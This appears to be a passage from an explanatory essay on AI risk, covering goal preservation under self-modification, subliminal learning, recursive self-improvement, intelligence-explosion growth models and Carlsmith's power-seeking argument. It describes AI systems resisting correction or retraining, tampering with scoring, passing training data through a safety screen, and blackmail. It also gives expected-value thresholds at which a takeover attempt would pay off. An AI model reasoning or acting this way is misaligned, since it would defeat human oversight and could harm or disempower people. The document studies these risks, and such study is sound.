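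So predicting whether an agent will seek a given kind of power can require knowing something about its goals. A system that mainly has to prevent one type of disaster may resemble the first agent, and one that searches for a rare scientific breakthrough may resemble the second. Tarsney argues that this difference matters less for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because both would want to be able to bring about almost any outcome.

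An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, regardless of what the power would let it do. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider such an aversion no more likely than an attraction, so the general tendency to seek power could remain. But developers can try to train this aversion into an AI, and how much of the tendency is left then depends on how well the training works.

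## What does self-improvement do to an agent's goals and to the time for correcting them?

Self-improvement means an AI raising its own capability or building a more capable successor. Even if developers train good goals into an AI, it may lose them as it improves itself if it can't protect them. If it does protect its goals through every change, it also protects any mistakes its designers made in them. Both problems get harder to fix if the changes come faster than people can check them.

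### Why an agent would protect its goal

In the talk that introduced the chess robot, Omohundro describes self-modification as unusually valuable and unusually risky. Its effects can last for the rest of an agent's existence, whether the agent speeds up its learning algorithm or accidentally alters its goal. An agent that loves books might, through a random error or a suggestion from an arsonist, come to want to burn them. By the agent's present standards, this change would be worse than failing, because its future self would work against what it now wants. Omohundro therefore expects capable agents to study themselves closely before changing anything, to make their goals explicit and to guard them.

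He also doubts that forbidding self-modification would work. If changing its code would serve its goal, the agent would have a reason to plan around any barrier to doing so. An agent built with a revulsion at editing its own code might build a second agent to run the improved version.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the agent has to store its goal somewhere in the physical world:

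- **The goal refers to itself.** An agent might want its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible. The best way to achieve that is to overwrite the function. Nobody is likely to build such an agent.
- **Storage is expensive.** An agent with a very long utility function might delete parts that it never expects to use.
- **A new goal deters enemies.** An agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and let its opponents see the change. They then have a reason not to attack. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

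The third exception could matter in a world with several powerful AIs. But in each case the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its current goal, so the exceptions are little help to a designer who wants to correct a mistake.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* rejects the argument on different grounds. It argues that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it still has, so an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing in this way. That may be right about irrationality, but Omohundro's prediction doesn't depend on whether dropping a goal is irrational. It assumes only that the agent scores its options by its present goal, as the paperclip maximiser in Häggström's reply does.

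### Which agents keep their goals?

Whether an agent scores its options like that depends on how people build it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compared three designs in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They deliberately gave their agents more freedom than any real system has, letting them replace their policy or utility function at any step.

One example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function by typing a certain command instead of a move. The new function always returns 1, the highest possible value.

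| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Does it foresee acting differently after a change? | Response to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever one it will have at the time | Makes no difference | Uses it |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Indifferent, so it may use it by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Leaves it alone |

The hedonistic agent can't do better than exploiting the bug, because it then rates every future as perfect. It no longer cares about chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its new score. The ignorant agent expects to behave as before however it modifies itself, so it can't tell a harmless change from a ruinous one.

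The realistic agent is the one Omohundro had in mind. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it switches to will also choose optimally by the original utility function. If a new policy would act worse by that standard in some situation the agent might meet, the agent foresees the loss, so switching can't be its best option. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

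The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function takes as input. A realistic chess agent might still hack the chessboard program so that it reports wins, much as the tomato-watering agent stood in the bucket.

The realistic agent is a mixed blessing for designers. If they gave it the wrong utility function and later try to fix it, Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist. Designing the agent to learn people's values as it goes doesn't automatically help, because if learning would change its utility function, a realistic agent has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop learning. This result is a clear case of the first danger, though it assumes an agent that optimises perfectly and knows exactly what each modification would do.

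### How imperfect agents lose their goals

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect optimisation. Their agent sometimes picks an action slightly worse than the best one, but never by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Without self-modification this does limited harm. With it, the worst-case loss at step $t$, compared with an unmodified agent in the same situation, is roughly

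$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate introduced earlier. The second term is the most that any agent could earn from that point on, if it can earn up to 1 per step.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the most the agent can earn from any point is 10. The worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. From step 67 the agent may lose everything. The worst-case loss grows because of discounting. A loss of 1 that is 44 steps away counts for only about 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a modification that leads to that loss. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss doesn't become total until after step 900.

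Other small errors, in the agent's utility function, beliefs or discount rate, do not get worse with time in this model. With the same numbers, a perfect optimiser whose utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step never loses more than 0.2 out of 10.

This result is compatible with the five-step argument, in which a small error in the goal becomes a large one, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the error stays below $\epsilon$ in every possible history. The proxies discussed earlier, such as delivery speed, don't meet that condition. So the theorem gives some reassurance that self-modification won't by itself enlarge a goal error, but none about what happens when a stronger agent reaches situations where the error was large all along.

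These are worst-case results, and real agents might deteriorate much more slowly or not at all. The model also includes no way to correct the agent and no limit on the changes it can make. Still, people can only build agents that optimise imperfectly, so the possibility of deterioration deserves to be taken seriously.

### How can an agent trust a smarter successor?

Everitt's realistic agent can foresee how each new version of itself would behave, but in practice an agent usually couldn't do that for a successor smarter than itself. MIRI's technical research agenda compares checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement with checking an AI general that has to run a whole war. Engineers might verify the drone's program with existing techniques. But the general is valuable because it finds strategies nobody has thought of, so nobody can list and check them in advance.

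If an agent could work out everything its successor would do, the successor wouldn't be smarter in any useful sense. Researchers at MIRI call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The agent therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, such as how it reasons and what it is trying to achieve. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) pointed out that the usual theory of expected utility doesn't describe this kind of trust. They reviewed work on agents that instead rely on formal proofs about their successors. They didn't expect real AIs to do this, but regarded proof as the best model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor.

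Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the most natural version of such an agent gets stuck. ("Tiling" means that each agent approves a successor much like itself, as identical tiles repeat across a floor.) The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955:

1. The parent takes an action only if it can prove, within some formal system $T$, that the action is safe.
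2. It considers building a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't predict the successor's actions, but it knows that a proof in $T$ will back each of them.
3. To approve the successor, the parent must show that such proofs are reliable. It needs to prove, for any action, "if $T$ proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$", it can already prove $P$. So the parent can establish the statement in step 3 only for actions it could have proved safe directly.
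5. The parent therefore can't give the successor general approval. If $T$ did prove the statement for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, provided $T$ can prove the weaker system reliable. The same limit applies to that successor, so each generation would have to reason with less powerful logic than the one before, which is an odd result for a theory of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the puzzle only partly solved.

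Neural networks don't act on formal proofs, so this result may not be relevant. According to MIRI's agenda, however, many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. Abram Demski, who has worked on the problem for years, has moved away from the logical approach. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski prefers probabilistic results, which seem strong enough without the "suspicious-looking solutions" of the logical ones.

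Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport have since proved that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself under certain assumptions, one of which is that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that assumption. If the agent's error about its own future choices is at most $\epsilon$, no self-modification can look more than $\epsilon$ better to it than staying unchanged. This is encouraging for a single decision, but given Tětek and colleagues' result, tolerating a small error at every step may be harmful over many steps.

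A self-improving language model probably won't fail because of the Löbian obstacle. The Vingean principle applies much more widely, both to an AI deciding what to build next and to developers deciding whether to release a model more capable than they are.

### Automatic approval of updates

Developers could let an AI propose changes to itself and have another program accept or reject them. Test suites, reward models and automated reviewers already do this kind of work. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such program can accept every real improvement, reject everything else and always finish.

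The proof builds a program that runs the check on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the check approves it and the right answer if the check rejects it. The check therefore either approves the program by mistake or rejects a real improvement. Adding randomness doesn't help if the check must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every case. Hiding the check makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists.

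One possible solution is to accept only updates that come with a proof of improvement. Amin proposes something similar in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, so that people can still prove things about a system that rewrites itself. If such a check is sound, it never approves a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it must also fail to approve infinitely many good ones.

Another way out is to test each update for a limited time, as developers normally do. The self-referring program then stops being a problem, because it would run out of time while simulating the check. But the limit creates a new problem, and this one needs no trickery. Suppose a system has to do ten tasks, and a benchmark counts only those it finishes within a minute. The original version gets all ten right but takes two minutes over each. Every update makes one task fast and breaks another:

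| Updates accepted | Measured score | Tasks it can really do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

All five updates raise the measured score and so pass the check, but the system ends up half as capable. The example shows only that this can happen, but people routinely accept updates based on partial measurements. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-testing with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss here, but someone has to stop and run the test.

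### Language models that help build their successors

With current systems, self-improvement mostly means that models write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly, requiring that the system also revise the process that produces its later improvements. The definition still allows people to approve each change.

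Even the capability of later versions is hard to predict from a test score. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code, producing a family tree of versions. They found a mismatch between an agent's score on a coding benchmark and its potential for further self-improvement. If scores are a poor guide to what a version's descendants will be able to do, there is little reason to expect them to predict what those descendants will aim for.

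Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to track drift directly. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeatedly criticise and revise its work for up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks, split equally among coding, mathematics and truthfulness. They measured "goal drift" with an index that combined changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical make-up of the answers, and ended a run if a cycle pushed the index above 0.44.

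| Tasks | Starting quality | Final quality | Average drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications, and most of the rest were overconfident answers. So the model improved cleanly on tasks where a program can check the answer, but on tasks that are harder to check it improved little and broke rules. This pattern is plausible and fits the other evidence on proxies.

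The drift figures are less informative because the index measures how much the answers change, and an answer can change a lot by getting better. A model could also acquire a different goal and keep writing in the same style. The paper reports some figures inconsistently, giving the share of tasks that settled before the last cycle as 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another. It is a useful attempt to monitor self-improvement, but it doesn't show that the model kept its goals.

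Other experiments show flaws passing from one version to the next. In one, described by Pu and colleagues, Roesner and Kohno tested Hyperagents, a system in which a "meta-agent" edits both an agent that does tasks and its own method of making improvements. They added tasks that used self-signed certificates, which are security credentials that no outside authority has vouched for. To complete these tasks, the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. They still did so after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks, presumably because nothing in those tasks penalised it.

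Somebody reading the system's instructions could have found that flaw, but training data can carry traits in a form that people can't read. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a "student" copy of the same original model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A misaligned teacher passed on some of its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

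The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If two networks start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher in general, whatever the outputs are about. The danger is therefore more limited for a company that trains each generation from scratch than for one that keeps fine-tuning copies of the same model.

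Screening the training data does not guarantee an aligned successor. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

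These experiments are evidence for the second danger, the unplanned loss or corruption of goals. They don't show a model protecting its own goal in its successors, as Omohundro's argument predicts, because Claude was following instructions in that stress test and no model in the other experiments was trying to pass anything on. For now, people decide which model succeeds which, and a flaw can survive because nobody tested for it. Pu and colleagues report that studies of systems that revise their own improvement process have focused on capability gains and have less often tested whether constraints survive or whether people can still intervene.

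### How fast could capability grow?

The more of AI research AI can do, the more its own capability affects the rate of progress. A simple model makes capability $C$ grow at a rate proportional to some power of itself:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k\,C^{\,r}$$

Here $k$ sets the initial pace and $r$ is the strength of the feedback. Each doubling of capability takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, then:

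| $r$ | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

When $r$ is below 1, AI speeds up research but growth still slows in percentage terms. At exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. Above 1, it accelerates, and at $r = 1.5$ the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months. Real growth would hit some limit before then. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" think $r$ will stay above 1 long enough for AI to go far beyond human ability. The table is an illustration and not a forecast, because "capability" has no natural unit.

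Thorstad, whose objections to power-seeking arguments came up earlier, also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that good ideas get harder to find, that research runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources used to increase it. According to economists cited in the paper, doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in areas such as chess.

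To see what harder ideas do to $r$, suppose progress depends on research effort $E$ as well as on how far the field has already come:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k\,E^{\lambda}\,C^{\,1-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a fixed number of people do the research, $E$ is constant and $r = 1-\beta$, which is below 1. If AI does the research and effort grows in proportion to its capability, $r = 1-\beta+\lambda$. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, automation raises $r$ from 0.6 to 1.2. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

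The chip figures even give some support to the case for an explosion. Over roughly four decades, research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled about twenty times. For steady growth in this model, the gain from extra effort must cancel the growing difficulty, so $4\lambda \approx 20\beta$ and $\lambda$ is about five times $\beta$. But making chips a million times denser doesn't produce a million times as much research. Thorstad's last point, that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs, is therefore the strongest objection to the case for an explosion.

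The AI researcher Ege Erdil argued in a 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that research needs experiments as well as thinking, and that AI labour can't easily replace the computers that run the experiments. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

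### Current evidence on AI doing AI research

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so 46% isn't the share of all research that AI can do. The tasks that agents still fail may also be the ones that delay projects.

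*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested a different skill, choosing which experiments to run. On eight open-ended research tasks, the model being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

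This result bears on Erdil's objection. An AI that learns more from each experiment needs less hardware for the same progress, so a shortage of compute slows it less. The shortage would still matter, because some questions can only be settled by an expensive training run. Eight tasks are a small sample, but the result is evidence against the assumption that AI would only add labor while people chose the experiments.

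Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and outsiders have typically overestimated the number. If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, AI researchers could speed it up without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because people find better algorithms by running experiments.

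In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, doubling every four to five months. So the starting pace is fast even if $r$ turns out to be 1 or a little less.

None of these figures measures $r$. Measuring it would require knowing how much faster progress gets when AI labour increases and everything else stays the same, but spending and compute are currently growing too. The evidence is strong that AI can do much of the research, but much weaker on whether this will produce accelerating growth. Erdil's argument about compute remains a good reason to doubt that it will.

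### Fewer rounds of test and repair

Speed matters to alignment because developers find many problems by testing a model, changing its training and testing it again. If each round takes two months and $r = 1$, with a doubling every year, developers get six rounds per doubling for as long as growth lasts. At $r = 1.5$, they get six rounds during the first doubling but only one during the fifth. The tenth doubling lasts 16 days, so the model they are repairing would be several generations out of date before they finished.

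Now suppose that an AI with a mistaken goal becomes able to resist correction after eight doublings. The developers have 48 rounds before that point if $r = 1$, and 19 if $r = 1.5$. At $r = 1$, 24 of the 48 rounds fall within the last four doublings, but at $r = 1.5$, fewer than four of the 19 do. The abilities that make correction difficult are most likely to appear during those last doublings, so at $r = 1.5$ most of the practice would be on models that don't have them yet. This assumes that people can judge the later models at all, which is a separate problem.

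AI could also shorten each round of testing and repair. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, described earlier, already beat human experts at finding training methods to counter known alignment failures. If testing and repair speed up as much as capability research, the number of rounds per doubling stays the same.

But some parts of a round are harder to speed up, because people need time to read the results, argue about what they mean and see how a released model behaves in ordinary use. If those parts take one month of a two-month round, even infinitely fast AI can only double the number of rounds. The work that AI does speed up also has to be trustworthy, and a model with a hidden flaw may be testing a successor that shares it. Developers could instead slow down until the checks finish, if competition allows it.

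Each round of correction might also achieve less. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a self-modifying agent changes the range of things it can learn, as well as what it has learned. If it expands that range without limit, a finite amount of corrective feedback may no longer generalise, because too many patterns would fit the same corrections. An agent could keep performing well while becoming harder to correct, and a developer who tested only its performance wouldn't notice.

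## What does the combination add, and when would an agent seek control over people?

Planning, resources and self-improvement can each make a mistaken goal more harmful. When one agent has all three, each also helps it get more of the others.

### A drug-discovery agent in three stages

Suppose a pharmaceutical company builds an agent to find new medicines. The agent's goal is to raise a score from a computer model that predicts how well a candidate drug would work. The score is a good proxy, except that it undercounts side effects that take years to appear.

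At first the agent can only plan. It runs on a fixed set of computers and proposes molecules and experiments, and people do everything else. The worst likely outcome is a drug that scores very well but damages patients' livers ten years later. That could hurt many people, but toxicologists or regulators might catch it, and the company can switch the agent off at any time. A higher score doesn't give the agent more computers or make it better at planning. But if the agent understands its own situation, it might recommend that the company buy it more hardware, and the company might well agree.

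Next, the company gives the agent a budget, a cloud-computing account and the authority to sign contracts. It can now pay outside laboratories for the short trials that raise scores and skip the long ones that would reveal the harm. If it expects the developers to add long-term side effects to the score, it has a reason to prevent that, since many of its best candidates would then do badly. Computing power also improves its plans, better plans earn money, and money buys more computing power. This feedback loop is slow while the agent's own abilities stay fixed. If a budget of \$10 million grows by 20% a year, it reaches about \$62 million after ten years, which is enough for a prosperous business but not enough to rival a government. But switching the agent off may now require action by a bank, a cloud provider and perhaps a court, and they would first have to agree that a profitable agent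 with excellent scores was doing something wrong.

Finally, the agent becomes able to improve its own algorithms. Erdil doubted an intelligence explosion because an agent with fixed hardware would soon run short of computing power for experiments, but this agent can buy more. In the growth model described earlier, money lets research effort rise along with capability. Better algorithms also make the agent a better investor and negotiator, so it earns money faster. Its search reaches molecules and business strategies far from anything the developers checked, so the flaw in the score can do more damage. If it is like Everitt's realistic agent, each version also has a reason to pass the flawed goal on unchanged. To stop it, people would have to notice the problem, agree on a response and act, all faster than the agent improves. It might also be better than they are at hacking and persuasion.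 Other AIs could help, if people can trust them.

Several things could interrupt this scenario. The score might have a maximum that the agent can reach with a modest budget. The agent might find it easier to tamper with the scoring model than to build a business empire, or the returns from its improvements might diminish quickly.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the worry into an argument with six premises. Each one assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

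1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. Those models also represent, with reasonable accuracy, what the systems would gain from having power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
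3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with a very large impact, for example by causing more than \$1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

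Premise 1 requires the combination of advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness in one system. Premise 4 includes resources among the things such a system would seek. Self-improvement isn't a premise, and Carlsmith puts less weight than some other writers on very fast growth or on one AI coming to dominate the world. Fast growth matters mainly to premise 5, because it leaves people less time to respond. The argument could therefore still work if Thorstad is right that there will be no intelligence explosion, though premise 5 would be less likely.

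Carlsmith estimated the probability of the whole argument at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. Because the argument has six premises, small changes in the probability of each can change the total a lot. If all six were equally probable, raising each from about 61% to 68% would double the total from 5% to 10%.

The harm in premise 5 also differs in kind from an ordinary accident, because a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. In the drug example, the agent that designed a dangerous medicine might try to prevent its recall if a recall would lower the agent's score.

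### Wanting some power and wanting enough

Thorstad accepts that many agents would find power useful but thinks an argument like Carlsmith's needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the much stronger claim that many agents would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

Most people want to be paid every month, but very few want total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they would fail. An AI that did want such control would need one of the two serious defects mentioned earlier, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting" (far too little weight on human disempowerment) and "rapid swamping" (another goal that outweighs it).

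Suppose the drug agent subtracts a penalty from its score for disempowering people. Before the penalty, it expects to score 1,000 points if people remain in charge and 100,000 if it controls every laboratory in the world. A penalty of 1 million points would leave it no reason to take control, but a penalty of 50,000 would be catastrophically underweighted, because the agent would still score higher by taking control.

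Suppose that self-improvement raises the score the agent could get by using the world's laboratories to 10 million points. The penalty of 1 million is no longer enough, although nobody has changed the agent's goal. So an aversion that is strong enough at one level of capability can be too weak at a higher one. This makes Thorstad's demand easier to meet for a self-improving agent than for one whose abilities stay fixed. The demand still isn't trivial, because if the score could never go above 5,000, even the smaller penalty would always be enough, and an agent that treated disempowering people as forbidden, whatever the reward, wouldn't weigh the reward against a penalty at all.

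### Absolute and near-absolute power

Tarsney gives a partial answer that depends on how much power is available. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, including the one it ranks first, so every expected-utility maximiser rates that position at least as highly as any other. No agent will have absolute power in practice, but an agent's expected utility changes smoothly with what it can bring about, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

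Tarsney's earlier result, that many options can't be ranked by power without knowing an agent's goals, matters much less when absolute power is within reach. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing powers, much like the present one, where even the strongest can't hope to come close to it. Seeking power there is very risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life, so convergence may predict relatively little.

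This is a good answer to the part of Thorstad's objection that concerns *how much* power an agent would want. If an agent could get nearly all power, it could want that much without an unusually strong desire for power. But this argument doesn't show that real AIs will lack an aversion to disempowering people. Tarsney acknowledges this and leaves open that future agents might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

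### When would an attempt be worthwhile?

Tarsney allows two exceptions to the pull of near-absolute power: an agent may already expect to do very well without it, or seeking it may cost too much. A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Let $S$ be the value the agent places on a successful attempt to take control, $F$ the value of a failed one and $N$ the value of not trying. If the chance of success is $p$, trying is worthwhile when

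$$pS + (1-p)F > N, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{N-F}{S-F}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent values taking control at 1, trying and failing at 0.1, and not trying at 0.6. Trying then has the higher expected value if the chance of success is above 56%. If not trying is worth 0.95, because the agent can get almost everything it wants while people stay in charge, the threshold is 94%.

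| Chance of success | Expected value of trying | Better than 0.6? | Better than 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.37 | No | No |
| 60% | 0.64 | Yes | No |
| 90% | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| 97% | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |

A more capable agent is more likely to succeed if it seeks control over people, which moves it down the table towards trying. An agent with easily satisfied goals has less to gain, so it needs better odds. Capability can also reduce the reason to seek control, because a better drug-discovery agent can achieve more by legitimate means. But as success approaches certainty, any remaining gain is enough to make trying worthwhile, unless something else counts against it.

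An easily satisfied agent may also lose its reason for restraint if it expects people to interfere. Suppose the agent values not trying to take control at 0.95 if the developers leave it alone, but there is a 40% chance that they will retrain it, which it values at 0.1. Not trying is then worth only 0.61, and the chance of success the agent needs to justify an attempt falls from 94% to 57%. Tarsney notes that an agent which finds most outcomes nearly ideal will particularly want the power to protect itself against the few it finds terrible.

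Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds considerations that fit the same formula. One is inhibition, the agent's dislike of what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying. If that lowers the value of success from 1 to 0.8, the first threshold rises from 56% to 71%, and the agent that values not trying at 0.95 never tries. Another is aversion to failure. If a failed attempt is worth −1 instead of 0.1, the first threshold rises from 56% to 80%. The value of success also depends on what the agent would actually win. Someone might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want one they could take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

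Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because it shows that Bostrom assumes the AI would give up almost nothing by taking over. By contrast, a person who wanted to spend the week with their family and make one paperclip wouldn't leave home for a month of hacking just to be slightly surer about the paperclip.

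In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that much of the classic case depends on this assumption of an easy takeover. If an AI can succeed by many different routes, it needn't worry about failure, and it can probably find a route that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions. A slight preference for being in control would then be enough. Carlsmith considers such an advantage "disturbingly plausible" if capabilities grow very quickly, but far from certain. The first superintelligence would arrive in a world that already contained many slightly weaker AIs, some of which would be guarding it. That helps only if the weaker AIs stay on people's side, and they could instead join forces against people or individually stop following instructions.

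A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* objected that a takeover can be possible and easy without being rational, because the agent may still lose more than it gains. The commenter gave their own case as an example: they fully share values with almost no one else on Earth, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered them. The example shows that conflicting goals don't always lead to conflict, but it is less reassuring about an agent that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

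### When is one agent's gain another's loss?

An agent might seek a great deal of power and still leave people with as much power as they had before, as in Tarsney's example of the deferential friends and their pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

The drug agent would face both situations when it sought electricity. Paying for a new power station need not leave anyone else with less, while buying up existing supplies would. Control over the score is different, because the developers either can change it against the agent's wishes or can't. An agent could therefore take something important from people long before it wanted enough resources to compete with them for land or energy. Tarsney leaves it to future work to establish formally when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal.

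### Attempts with no real chance of success

The calculation assumes an agent that judges its chances fairly well. Carlsmith distinguishes "easy" power-seeking, where the AI's plan would very likely succeed, from "non-easy" power-seeking, and argues that people should worry even about AIs that are well short of an overwhelming advantage. In the illustration, an agent that values not trying at 0.6 would accept a 40% risk of failure.

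Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, expects some dangerous attempts to have no plausible chance of success at all. He gives two reasons:

- An AI may be drawn to power for its own sake. Reinforcement learning could instil the tendency, or training could bring out a power-seeking character from among the many that a model can play.
- AI abilities are uneven. A model may be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, and poor at judging whether a particular action helps a larger plan.

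Such a model could carry out each dangerous step competently even if its overall plan was hopeless. For example, the drug agent might break into a hospital network and disable it to get more computing power, as part of a scheme to control the pharmaceutical industry. The scheme would fail, but patients could die in the meantime.

In terms of the formula, the agent might believe its chance of success is 60% when it is really 1%, or it might value the attempt itself. Either way, making success less likely wouldn't necessarily deter it. Taylor concludes that this danger will arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking, and recommends more work on what Carlsmith calls option control, which means limiting what an AI can do instead of relying on what it wants.

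Taylor's argument is plausible. Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude's blackmail partly to patterns from science fiction, which is some evidence that models can pick up bad behaviour without calculating that it would benefit them. But Taylor's argument supports a different conclusion from Carlsmith's fifth premise. A hopeless attempt to take control might do great damage without permanently disempowering people, and it might also alert them while they could still respond.

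### MIRI's case for extinction

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *The Problem* that human extinction, not just a loss of control, is the default outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

Their reasoning starts from the claims that a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently and that current training won't give it the right ones. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. Those tastes were a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI with similarly unreliable goals would treat people who tried to change or stop it as obstacles. MIRI then gives three ways in which this could lead to extinction:

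- **Resources.** People depend on air, water, food and sunlight, and the matter and energy involved would be useful for almost any other goal.
- **Competition.** People could threaten the AI by building a second superintelligence with different goals.
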